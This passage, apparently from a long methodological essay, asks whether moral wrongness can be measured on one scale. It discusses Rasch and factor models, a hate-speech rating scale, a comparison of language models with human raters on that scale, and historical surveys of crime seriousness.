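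Zheng's method needs at least one anchor, a question that works the same way in both groups. Without one, a real difference between the groups looks the same as a shift in every question. This is a serious limitation for a scale of wrongness. If raters give insults to a religion higher marks than insults to a football club on every question, the model will put the religious insults higher on the scale, whether they are worse or the raters have a bias that affects all the questions equally. Tests for differential functioning can't distinguish these cases, because they only detect bias that affects some questions more than others.

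### More flexible models

Rasch researchers treat poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the construct, and revise those instead of the model. Other psychometricians choose a model with weaker assumptions. The graded response model has a slope $a$ for each question:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{response } k \text{ or higher})}{P(\text{response below } k)}=a(\theta-b_k)$$

The slope is how sharply the answers change with severity, and $b_k$ is the severity at which response $k$ or higher becomes more likely than not. Consider two yes-or-no questions with $b=0$ and slopes of 2 and 0.5. For a text at $\theta=1$, the chances of a yes are 0.88 and 0.62. For a text at $\theta=-1$, they are 0.12 and 0.38, so which question is more likely to get a yes depends on the text. This violates the Rasch model, even though there is only one dimension and both questions put the texts in the same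 order. A failure of the Rasch model therefore isn't enough to show that wrongness has several dimensions.

Raters can differ in similar ways. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), many newer models allow some raters to be more consistent than others, but usually still keep each rater's threshold the same for everything they rate. That may be unrealistic if raters are biased.

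Multidimensional models replace $\theta$ with positions on two or more dimensions. For example, a threat might score 2 for danger and 0 for contempt, while a slur scores 0 for danger and 2 for contempt. A question that weights danger at 0.9 and contempt at 0.1 puts the threat far above the slur, and a question with the opposite weights reverses the order. Adding up the answers would still give each text a single score, but the mix of questions would determine which text scored as worse.

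A bifactor model is a compromise between a single scale and several separate ones. In this model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks, a general factor affects every question, and each group of questions also has its own specific factor, uncorrelated with the general one. Moral ratings might then have a general factor of wrongness plus specific factors for violence, dishonesty and disrespect. The model splits the variance in each question into a general part, a specific part and a remainder. If a question correlates with the general factor at 0.7 and with its specific factor at 0.5, the general factor accounts for 49 percent of its variance and the specific factor for 25 percent.

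### What a strong general factor shows

A strong general factor shows that scores on the questions tend to rise and fall together, which can make a total score useful for prediction. It is much weaker evidence that a single property causes the answers.

Almost any set of positively correlated questions will produce a general factor. *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues, 2017) therefore concludes that fitting a model with a general factor doesn't test whether that factor exists, an argument quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*. The correlations could instead arise because the things measured affect one another, which intelligence researchers call mutualism. For example, a larger vocabulary may help a child learn arithmetic, and learning arithmetic may help the child's vocabulary grow, so the two skills become correlated without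 a common cause. Something similar could happen with moral ratings if seeing an act as disrespectful makes people notice the harm it does.

A good fit is also weak evidence for a bifactor model. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues note that the model can fit very dissimilar patterns of data, including implausible ones. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* concludes from simulations of intelligence data that a network of abilities that affect one another explains the bifactor model's success more plausibly than a true bifactor structure does.

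Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how strongly answers to a set of questions are related, is even less informative about dimensions. Suppose a test has 20 questions about danger and 20 about contempt, with correlations of 0.5 between questions in the same set and zero between questions in different sets. Alpha for all 40 questions is 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. Alpha rises with the number of questions, and *Refactor Analysis* (2026) compares alternatives meant to depend less on that number.

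*Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (2021) proves a result that is particularly relevant to wrongness. A one-factor model can fit questionnaire answers perfectly even if the factor behind one person's answers is unrelated to the factor behind the next person's, as long as each person's answers all depend on a single factor. The paper describes this extreme case as unlikely for questionnaires.

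The equivalent for moral ratings is that raters judge each *act* on its own ground. They may judge a threat entirely by its danger, a slur by its contempt and a theft by the loss it causes. A very dangerous threat then gets high marks on every question, and so does a very contemptuous slur. Answers to the questions correlate strongly across acts and one factor appears, although danger, contempt and loss have nothing in common. This seems more plausible for acts than for people. Researchers would have to ask raters to compare a threat and a slur directly, or find some other link between the types of act, to learn whether a threat scored 2 is as bad as a slur scored 2.

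### Michell's objection

In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the psychologist Joel Michell makes the more basic objection that psychometricians assume the properties they study are quantities, without testing this and mostly without noticing it. When a model fits badly, they question other assumptions, such as the number of dimensions, but rarely this one. A good fit often means little, because they have usually thrown out the questions that fit badly. With enough effort, Michell says, one can build a test to fit any model.

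The levels of a quantity must have a complete, transitive order, and they must also add, so that a larger level consists of a smaller one plus a definite remainder. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another, but according to Michell none explains what would make a question exactly twice as hard. Explaining what would make a slur exactly twice as wrong as a lie is at least as difficult.

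Michell also finds a paradox in how these models infer distances from answers. The rater with $\alpha=1.5$ flags comment B 38 percent of the time and comment C 62 percent of the time, and the model infers the distance between B and C from the rater's inconsistency. Without any error, the rater would never flag B and always flag C, and the answer for C would be the same whether its $\theta$ was 2.5 or 25. Perfect observation would leave only an order, whereas in other sciences better observation makes measurements more precise. Michell compares these distances to planets that astronomers think they see through a haze but that vanish when it clears.

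Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They concede that item response models don't directly test whether a property is a quantity, because the models test that assumption together with several others. But they consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Researchers also regularly reject these models for fitting badly. And the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement, the theory Michell recommends for testing whether something is a quantity.

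That theory does make predictions that go beyond order. In the invented data below, the raters within each group share a threshold.

| Share who flag the text | Lax raters (high $\alpha$) | Middling raters | Strict raters (low $\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| Text B | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Text C | 40% | 45% | 54% |

Every group flags A most and C least, and strict raters flag every text most, so the order is perfect. But middling raters flag A more often than strict raters flag B (60 to 55), and lax raters flag B more often than middling raters flag C (50 to 45). If the effects of text and rater add, then

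$$\theta_A-\alpha_{\text{mid}}>\theta_B-\alpha_{\text{strict}}\quad\text{and}\quad\theta_B-\alpha_{\text{lax}}>\theta_C-\alpha_{\text{mid}}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\theta_A-\alpha_{\text{lax}}>\theta_C-\alpha_{\text{strict}}$, so lax raters should flag A more often than strict raters flag C. They flag it less often (52 to 54), so no additive scale can produce this table. The table violates a condition psychometricians call double cancellation. Michell argues that only comparisons like this one, between a worse text with laxer raters and a milder text with stricter ones, can distinguish a quantity from a mere ordering.

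Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider this test useful but not decisive. A real quantity might affect people's answers in a way that isn't additive, and the data would then fail the test even though the quantity existed. Linacre responds differently in an exchange with Ward, saying that the Rasch model needs only an ordinal property to start with. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* presents the same school's view that the model turns ordinal counts into linear measures, with fit statistics to detect departures from the model.

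Michell seems to be right that a good fit wouldn't prove that wrongness comes in equal units. Equal distances on a Rasch scale mean equal changes in the log-odds of raters' answers, which is a fact about raters. Many uses need only a ranking, though. Michell discusses models by Robert Mokken that rank things without measuring the distances between them. These models assume only that the chance of a yes rises with the latent property and that the curves for different questions don't cross. A ranking is enough for a site that holds its worst comments for review, but it can't support a researcher's claim that one model's outputs are twice as harmful as another's.

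### Causes or effects of wrongness

So far, the models have treated wrongness as something that causes people's answers. Psychometricians call such a construct reflective, because its indicators reflect it. In a formative construct, the indicators make up the construct instead. With $\eta$ for the construct and $x_j$ for indicator $j$, the two kinds of model are

$$x_j=\lambda_j\eta+\varepsilon_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\zeta,$$

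where $\lambda_j$ and the $\beta$s are weights, $\varepsilon_j$ is error and $\zeta$ stands for causes that the researchers left out.

Socioeconomic status is the usual example of a formative construct. Graduating from college raises a person's status, but raising their status in another way, such as through an inheritance, doesn't give them a degree. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, shows that researchers who treat income and education as interchangeable indicators of status can reach opposite conclusions about its effects, depending on which one they use. In 2016, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while more educated Americans were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. People with higher incomes reported less stress, while people with more education reported more.

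The indicators of a formative construct don't need to correlate. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns that researchers who drop weakly correlated indicators can end up measuring something narrower under the old name. For example, a wrongness scale might ask about injury, threats, humiliation and deception. Fraud involves deception but seldom injury or threats, so the deception question would correlate poorly with the rest. Removing it would improve the fit, but even a ruinous fraud would then score very low.

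This objection is strong for questions about the features of an act. Injury and deception help make an act wrong, and it would be odd to say that the act's wrongness caused the injury. The objection is weaker for questions about people's reactions, such as "How wrong was it?", "How angry does it make you?" and "How much punishment does it deserve?" A judgment that an act is seriously wrong could well cause all three answers. If so, a reflective model is reasonable for these answers, and they should correlate highly. But similar wording can also produce high correlations, and Kruasom stresses that a good model fit can't establish which kind of construct researchers have.

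Kruasom also describes a model that combines the two, in which some variables cause the latent property and others are its effects. Researchers can test this model. If injury and deception affect people's reactions only through a single judgment of wrongness, their relative weights must be the same for every reaction. For example, if injury counts twice as much as deception for how wrong people call an act, it must also count twice as much for how angry they are and how much punishment they want. If it counts twice as much for one reaction and eight times as much for another, a single number can't explain both.

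Researchers could also define wrongness as a weighted total and choose the weights themselves. That would be a legitimate index, but choosing the weights would be a moral decision. If researchers instead estimate the weights from data, the weights depend on which outcomes they try to predict, so two studies can use the same name for different things. Antonoplis describes this problem for socioeconomic status and recommends studying income, education and the other conditions separately. A safety classifier could similarly report separate scores for injury, deception and humiliation.

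### Results that would count

Any test has to cover unlike acts, since ten questions about insults can at most support a scale of insults. These results would count for one scale of wrongness:

- Raters with different thresholds put thefts, slurs and broken promises in the same order, including when they compare them directly.
- The order stays the same when researchers change the raters or leave out some of the questions.
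- After researchers allow for severity, the remaining variation in the answers doesn't cluster by type of wrong.
- Features such as injury and deception have the same relative weights for every kind of reaction.

These would count against it:

- Stable groups of raters rank types of wrong in opposite orders, for instance blasphemy above theft in one group and below it in the other.
- Rater thresholds change with the topic, so that someone who is strict about slurs is lax about fraud.
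- A model with several dimensions predicts new ratings clearly better than the best model with one.

Failures of double cancellation would be evidence against equal units but not against a common order. A high Cronbach's alpha, a strong general factor or a well-fitting bifactor model would be only weak evidence for a single scale. Low correlations between the features of acts would also be weak evidence against one.

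## Hate speech as a test of a single scale

Researchers have planned, built and checked a single scale for one kind of objectionable content, hate speech. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) wanted to replace the usual yes-or-no label with a position on a scale running from support for a group of people to calls for its extermination. They argue that labeling comments as hateful or not is like forecasting a 55 percent chance of "hot" weather and a 45 percent chance of "cold."

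### Building the scale

The researchers first proposed eight levels of speech: genocidal, violent, dehumanizing, hostile, biased, neutral, supportive, and counterspeech, which answers other people's hate. They ranked the hateful levels as steps on a path toward genocide. Radio broadcasts in Rwanda, for example, called the Tutsi cockroaches before the mass killing.

They then wrote ten questions to cover different parts of the line. Nine had five answer options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." The table shows the difficulty that Kennedy and colleagues estimated for each question and the number of answer options left after the researchers merged some. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) later reported those numbers of options.

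| What the question asks about | Difficulty | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 | 5 of 5 |
| Disrespect for the group | −2.26 | 5 of 5 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 | 4 of 5 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 4 of 5 |
| Calling the group inferior or superior | −0.51 | 2 of 5 |
| Dehumanizing the group | 0.61 | 2 of 5 |
| Humiliating the group | 0.63 | 3 of 5 |
| Hate speech, according to a given definition | 0.86 | 2 of 3 |
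| Calling for violence | 2.22 | 2 of 5 |
| Calling for the killing of a large group | 3.11 | 2 of 5 |

The questions rise in difficulty from general negativity to mass killing, as the researchers had expected. They kept all ten questions but merged answer options that raters didn't use consistently, so the one about mass killing became a yes-or-no question.

The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Less than 1 percent of online comments are hate speech, so the researchers used preliminary models to find more comments near the two ends of the scale. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States and gave each one 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set illustrating the different levels, and each of the other comments went to four raters. The method requires overlapping assignments, so the researchers connected any two raters through a short chain of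 shared comments.

Kennedy and colleagues excluded 31.6 percent of the raters before they estimated the final scale. Many were clearly careless. One cluster of raters reported that only about one of their 26 comments concerned any group, although at least six did. Others gave answers too unpredictable for the model, which is often a sign of carelessness too, but a careful rater who ranked comments by a different standard would also look unpredictable. Removing such careful raters makes a single scale fit better, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would have been with every careful rater included.

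### How well the scale fits

The fit statistics for the ten questions lay between 0.85 and 1.19, close to the ideal value of 1. The reliability of the comments' scores was 0.94. By the model's own estimate, then, 94 percent of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between comments and the rest is error. Rasch researchers have a formula for converting reliability into a number of distinguishable levels:

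$$G=\sqrt{\frac{0.94}{1-0.94}}\approx 3.96,\qquad \frac{4G+1}{3}\approx 5.6.$$

That makes five or six levels instead of the planned eight. The reference comments, each rated 500 to 1,200 times, also support using fewer levels. Their average scores rose with each level of hatefulness, but hostile comments scored almost as high as dehumanizing ones, and violent comments almost as high as genocidal ones. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each of these pairs, which would leave six levels.

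The end of the scale furthest from hate also changed. The original plan put counterspeech there, but Sachdeva and colleagues replaced it with supportive speech. Their order fits the original examples better, since a supportive comment scored −2.99 and a piece of counterspeech scored −0.82. So the order of the levels wasn't completely fixed in advance.

Reliability also depends on which comments researchers include. The researchers deliberately looked for extreme comments, which are easy to tell apart. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which uses part of the corpus, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.31. With a reliability of 0.94, this implies a typical error of about 0.57. If scores on an ordinary site had a standard deviation of 1 and the error stayed the same, reliability would fall to about 0.68.

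An error of this size also matters near a cut-off. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* says that a score above 0.5 is approximately hate speech, a score below −1 is supportive speech or counterspeech, and anything between is neutral or ambiguous. For a comment that scores 0.5, a 95 percent range would run from about −0.6 to 1.6. That range covers most of the neutral or ambiguous band and extends above 1.51, the score of the dehumanizing speech example.

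The scale still contains much more information than a yes-or-no vote, because two comments that everyone calls hate speech can have very different scores. Raters also answered yes or no to whether a comment was hate speech, and their level of agreement explained only 36 percent of the variation in the scores.

### What one dimension assumes

In a Rasch model, a comment's score depends only on who rated it and the total points they gave. With the options in the table, each rater can give up to 21 points. A yes to the question about mass killing adds one point, and so does moving from "disrespectful" to "strongly disrespectful." The mass killing question has a higher difficulty, but this doesn't give it more weight.

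Suppose someone posts a calm, polite essay in favor of exterminating a minority. A rater might give it 3 points each for sentiment, disrespect and attacking the group, and 1 each for insult, inferiority, hate speech, violence and killing, for a total of 14. A crude tirade that doesn't mention violence could get every point except those for violence and killing, for a total of 19. The tirade would score as more hateful, though most people would probably consider the essay worse. The scale avoids this problem most of the time because people who call for killing a group in an online comment usually insult it as well.

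The correlations between questions also raise some doubt about a single dimension. Violence and killing correlated at 0.93, and insult and disrespect at 0.89. If a single factor explained both correlations, violence would have to correlate with that factor at 0.93 or more and insult at 0.89 or more, so violence and insult would correlate with each other at 0.83 or more. But Sachdeva and colleagues describe the questions about violence and killing as only weakly correlated with the others. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they used rank correlations, which tend to be low when few comments call for violence. Still, incitement may well be a second dimension, and fit statistics for individual questions aren't good at detecting one.

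Kennedy and colleagues chose a one-dimensional model instead of letting the data determine the number of dimensions. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) left that number open in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* and found that ten raters of comments on immigration split into two groups, whose scales of racism correlated at 0.60.

### From ten answers to a score

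Kennedy and colleagues also trained a neural network to score new comments. The network takes the text, with known slurs marked, and a rater threshold, and outputs a probability for each possible answer to the ten questions. The researchers draw many sets of answers at random according to these probabilities, and the Rasch model, with the question difficulties held fixed, converts them into one score. If they had kept only the most likely answer to each question, the network could have produced only a few dozen different scores.

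Scores computed from the ten predicted answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores based on human ratings. The toxicity score from Perspective, the comment-scoring service, reached 0.66, although Jigsaw designed it to measure something slightly different. A network that predicted the score directly from the text did as well as the ten-answer method, so predicting the answers first loses almost no accuracy. It also lets a moderator see whether a high score comes from insults or threats. But the network's typical error was about 1.1, and the neutral band is only 1.5 wide.

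### Raters and targets

The Rasch model assumes that each rater applies the same threshold to every comment. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested this by estimating separate thresholds for comments about Black people and comments about white people for each of 4,276 people who had rated both. For the typical Black rater, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.42 times as high when the comment was about Black people. For the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. The thresholds of liberals and conservatives also differed by target, as did those of women and men.

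A factor of 1.42 in the odds equals a shift of 0.35 on the scale, about the distance between the researchers' examples of a hostile comment (1.18) and a dehumanizing one (1.51). The order of two similar comments about different groups can therefore depend on who rates them. But the shift is small compared with the whole scale, so raters with different leanings could still agree on most comparisons between a mild comment and an extreme one.

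### Nine language models as raters

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same ten questions about 5,990 comments from the corpus. They chose comments for which at least three quarters of the human raters agreed on which group the comment concerned. They then built a second scale from the models' answers alone and compared it with the human one.

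The two scales put the comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. This is good evidence for an ordinal scale of hatefulness. However, if both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off at the middle of each scale would still lead to different decisions on about one comment in eight.

The distances between the questions changed more. At the lower end, disrespect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales. At the upper end, dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. Under the Rasch model, a new set of raters can shift all the difficulties by the same amount but can't stretch one part of the scale. If the models were just answering more consistently than people do, the lower end should have stretched as well, because consistent answers produce longer distances in a Rasch model. So equal distances on the human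 scale don't correspond to equal distances on the models' scale, even though the order of the comments is similar.

The models also used the five answer options inconsistently for dehumanization, violence and genocide, where a higher option didn't always mark a more hateful comment. It did for sentiment, disrespect, humiliation and attack. Agreement between the models was still fairly high for dehumanization (0.72, where 1 is perfect) and violence (0.76), but it was only 0.55 for genocide. Human raters had trouble with the same questions, so the researchers had already reduced them to two options. Perhaps a comment either calls for killing a group or doesn't, and "agree" and "strongly agree" mainly express how sure the rater is. The scale would then distinguish extreme comments by which questions get a yes, and the strength of each yes would add little.

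### Stricter models and different readings

Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the human scale. All nine had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. Their thresholds ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to those of people.

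Invariance allows for such differences, but if a site replaces its human raters with a model and doesn't correct for the differences, it will block more comments at the same cut-off.

One correction per model isn't enough, however. Of the 90 model-question pairs, 30 needed their own statistically significant correction. All nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but most were less likely than expected to say that one dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and demanded that they learn the language. Sixty-five percent of people called it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. About 88 percent of both people and models called a comment about disabled people violent, but 75 percent of people also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models.

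Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the severe questions more literally. The models may even be giving the better answers. The dehumanization question uses comparing people to an animal as its example, and Kennedy and colleagues appear to have chosen the comment about the immigrant to illustrate mere hostility. People may form an overall impression that a comment is vile and then say yes to each question that follows. That habit would help a one-dimensional model fit human answers, but the fit would reflect how people fill in questionnaires. It wouldn't show that insult, dehumanization and incitement are degrees of one thing.

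The order of the questions also affected the models' answers, whereas on an invariant scale a rater's threshold wouldn't depend on question order. When the researchers put the genocide question first and the sentiment question last, most models flagged less. The change was significant for Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3, the four least capable of the nine. For GPT-OSS, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half.

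The most widespread failure was that the models' thresholds varied with the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups, 82 needed a significant correction. All the models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds than expected, and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

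With thousands of ratings, even small corrections can be statistically significant, so the count of 82 is little guide to their size. The pattern still matters for a cut-off. If a model's threshold is 0.3 lower than usual for comments about one group and 0.3 higher for comments about another, two comments that people consider equally hateful would score 0.6 apart, and subtracting the model's average threshold wouldn't remove that gap.

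These corrections measure how far the models depart from the scores of a mostly white American panel, whose thresholds varied with the target, so they also don't show that the models are biased in any absolute sense. If the human scores for comments about Muslims are too low, a model that flags those comments more readily could be closer to the truth.

### From hate speech to wrongness

The hate speech scale relies on the tendency of hateful features to occur together. A comment that calls for violence against a group usually also insults it and shows disrespect, so the number of points it collects is a reasonable guide to how extreme it is. Wrongs in general don't follow this pattern, since fraud rarely includes a slur and murder needn't involve a lie. If raters answered questions about lying, insults, theft and killing, a swindler who lies to a customer, insults him and takes $5 would collect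 more points than someone who quietly poisons a relative.

Nobody asked raters to compare calls for genocide with insults, so the difficulties of the questions don't show that raters considered calls for genocide worse, either. The question about killing is difficult because few comments in the corpus get a yes. Kennedy and colleagues decided that genocide belongs at the top, and the ratings show that comments mostly follow the order they chose. Committing to an order in advance was a strength, because the data could have contradicted it, and in places they did. But almost everyone would accept that calls for genocide are worse than insults, whereas researchers have no comparably obvious order to start from for theft, slurs and broken promises.

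The scale also doesn't cover most wrongs. Eight of the ten questions ask about the group a comment concerns, and raters skipped them when a comment didn't mention a group. Raters would skip the question about violence for a death threat against a neighbor unless the threat concerned the neighbor's race, religion or a similar trait.

All the raters lived in the United States, and over 80 percent were white. Kennedy and colleagues expect that even other English-speaking countries would need a broader account of hate speech, because their cultures and vulnerable groups differ. Judgments about wrongs such as blasphemy or disloyalty could vary at least as much. The language models provide some evidence that the order of comments doesn't depend on one panel, but they aren't a fully independent check, because their training data includes human writing and possibly this public corpus.

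The project shows that, within one domain, people and language models can roughly agree on the order of severity even when their thresholds differ. To extend the scale to different kinds of wrongs, researchers would need questions that apply to all of them. Questions about insults or violence don't, so the scale would have to depend on overall verdicts such as "How wrong is this?" Of the ten questions, the one closest to an overall verdict asked whether a comment is hate speech, and on that question all nine models departed from the human scale in the same direction.

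## Surveys that rate crimes and moral violations

Since the 1920s, researchers have asked people to compare very different offenses, including murder, burglary, bribery, drug dealing and truancy. Most of these surveys ask how serious each offense is overall. They therefore come closer than any scale of insults to testing whether very different wrongs can be ranked in a single order. The raters of the hate speech corpus, for example, never had to compare a slur with a theft.

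### Differences between acts and differences between people

Ratings can vary because people think some acts are more serious than others, or because they disagree about the same act. A statistical analysis can detect one kind of variation and miss the other completely. In the invented data below, all four raters share a scale with littering at 2, theft at 5 and assault at 8, and each answer differs from those values by one point.

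| | Littering | Theft | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cal | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Dee | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Everyone ranks the acts in the same order, and any two raters' answers correlate at about 0.8 or more. But factor analysis usually starts from correlations across people, such as whether those who rate littering high also rate theft high. Here they don't. Ann and Ben both give littering a 3, but one of them gives theft a 6 and the other a 4. Cal and Dee both give littering a 1, and they also split between a 6 and a 4 on theft. The correlation is zero for every pair of acts, so the analysis finds no common factor, even though the acts lie on a single scale.

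The reverse can also happen. If the raters think all three acts are equally bad, and Ann rates every act 2, Ben 4, Cal 6 and Dee 8, one factor explains all the variation. That factor is how strict the raters are, and the acts don't differ on it.

A factor found among people describes how people differ, but it can still be relevant to a scale of acts, because more than one such factor suggests that raters' thresholds change with the topic.

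### Distances from votes

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked 266 University of Chicago students to compare 19 offenses, including homicide, adultery, libel, smuggling and vagrancy. The students saw all 171 possible pairs and underlined the offense in each pair that they considered more serious. They had to choose one even if they were guessing.

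Thurstone wanted distances as well as an order, and inferred them from the size of the majorities. If 90 percent of people say that A is worse than B, and only 55 percent say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To put numbers on this, Thurstone assumed that impressions of each offense vary around an average in a bell-shaped curve. For offenses $k$ and $a$,

$$x_{ka}=\frac{S_k-S_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_a^2}},$$

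where $S$ is an offense's position on the scale, $\sigma$ is how much impressions of it vary, and $x_{ka}$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the share of votes for $k$. Seduction, then a crime, had a position of 2.27 and a spread of 0.44, and forgery had 1.56 and 0.61. This gives an $x$ of 0.94, so 83 percent of the students should have called seduction worse. In fact, 82 percent did. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

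This is respectable evidence that unlike offenses share a common order. If the majorities had formed a circle, like those of the three raters who ranked a theft, a slur and a lie, the best predictions would have missed by about 17 points. The scale did reverse one pair. In the direct comparison, 56 percent of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked highest on the scale because its position also depended on comparisons with the other 17 offenses. Thurstone thought the reversal might only be noise.

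The distances are harder to defend. Thurstone's reasoning starts from one person whose impressions fluctuate, but the data were single votes from 266 people, which Thurstone calls a weak point in the argument. A long distance on this scale therefore means that few people dissent, and when nobody dissents, the method can't calculate a distance. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, notes that researchers are advised to treat majorities of 98 percent or more as missing data. Raising the majority from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.025 standard deviations to the distance between two offenses, but raising it from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.27, so a few stray votes can have a large effect. This is close to Michell's paradox, since the method is least able to measure the differences people are most certain about.

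The order has also changed over time. The Chicago students ranked all four of the listed sex offenses above every property offense. Trynes recounts that when Clyde Coombs repeated the study in the 1960s, rape had dropped to second place, and the other sex offenses had fallen relative to crimes against property and persons. A later American study found that the trend had continued. Thurstone had cautioned that the scale measured seriousness as the students judged it, and that their judgments might be quite wrong by some other standard.

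### Numbers for crimes

In 1964, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an index of delinquency based on a more direct method, magnitude estimation, in which people say how many times as serious an offense is as a standard one. The largest study of this kind was conducted in 1977, and the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published it in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*, by Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues. Interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a bicycle from the street had a score of 10 and asked them to score other offenses in proportion. Each person rated 25 events from a list of 204. The researchers then rescaled the answers, using the theft of one dollar as the unit.

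| Score | Event |
|---|---|
| 72.1 | A bomb in a public building kills 20 people |
| 43.9 | A bomb in a public building kills one person |
| 39.2 | A man stabs his wife to death |
| 39.1 | A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water, and 20 people die |
| 33.8 | Someone runs a narcotics ring |
| 27.9 | A woman stabs her husband to death |
| 24.5 | A bomb in a public building injures nobody |
| 16.9 | A legislator takes a $10,000 bribe from a company |
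| 9.6 | A burglar steals $1,000 from a home |
| 6.4 | An employer rejects a qualified person because of race |
| 1.4 | Someone smokes marijuana |
| 0.2 | A child under 16 plays truant |

Survey respondents can evidently rank a bribe, a burglary and a poisoned water supply in one list, and the rankings are mostly sensible. Violent crimes generally score above property crimes, and crimes with worse outcomes usually score higher.

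Some crimes scored lower than milder versions of the same crime, which gives some idea of the scale's precision. A bomb that injured one person scored 33.0, and one that injured 20 people scored 30.5. A beating that needed no medical treatment scored 7.3, while one that put the victim in the hospital scored 6.9. The Bureau suggests this may happen because nobody saw all 204 events, so the people who rated the worse outcome may not have had the milder one to compare it with. A difference of a few points between unlike crimes, such as the narcotics ring and an airplane hijacking for ransom (32.7), therefore means little.

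The Bureau also says that a score of 20 means "twice as serious" as a score of 10. That requires a ratio scale, and Trynes objects that magnitude estimation has no true zero. The scores also don't add up the way amounts of harm would. The first death raises the bombing's score by 19.4 points, from 24.5 to 43.9, while the next 19 deaths add a total of 28.2 points, about 1.5 each. This may be because people think the decision to plant a bomb accounts for most of the wrong, or because they run out of large numbers, but we can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone.

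Prosecutors have used such scores to help decide which cases deserve priority. Roth (1978), in *Prosecutor Perceptions of Crime Seriousness*, describes PROMIS, a computer system for busy prosecutors' offices that gave each case a seriousness score from the Sellin and Wolfgang index. At least 91 jurisdictions had installed PROMIS or were doing so, but some of the people installing it doubted whether perceptions from 1964 were still valid. Roth therefore had 909 prosecutors rate crimes from a new list of 263.

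Six of the crimes were also in the original index. On a logarithmic scale, the prosecutors' scores for these crimes correlated closely with the original scores ($R^2$ = 0.925), and even more closely with the scores of inmates at a New Jersey prison (0.995). But the ratios between scores had changed. In the original index, an assault that killed the victim scored 3.89 times as high as one that put the victim in the hospital. That ratio was 3.00 in a repeat with Pennsylvania students ten years later, and 2.06 among the prosecutors. The range also varied by jurisdiction. The prosecutors as a whole scored a fatal assault about 15 times as high as a $10 theft, but those in one jurisdiction scored it only about 6 times as high.

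Several prosecutors explained the smaller gap by saying that chance partly determines whether an assault victim dies, and that whether a thief takes $50 or $1,000 from an empty room depends on what is there. They therefore gave less weight to the outcome than to the fact that an assault or theft took place. Philosophers have long debated this view of what makes an act serious under the name of moral luck. Subtracting a constant from a strict rater's scores would not correct for this view.

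### How much people agree

Peter Rossi and colleagues (1974) asked residents of an American city to rate crimes on a nine-point scale, and concluded that people broadly agree on which crimes are more serious. The sample included 125 white and 75 black residents. Trynes reports that in a later reanalysis by Terance Miethe, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 across all the crimes. *Measuring crime seriousness perceptions* (Stylianou, 2003) reviews four decades of such research, most of it based on surveys. Many of these studies find similar agreement between men and women, between rich and poor, or between countries.

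Agreement between group averages is a weak test of whether individuals agree, however. In the study by Rossi and colleagues, a typical person's ratings correlated at only 0.54 with the whole sample's averages. If individual ratings differ from a common order only by random deviations, this implies that two people's ratings would correlate at about 0.29. The averages for two random groups of 100 people would still correlate at about 0.98, because the deviations would mostly cancel out. The shared order exists, but it accounts for less than a third of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

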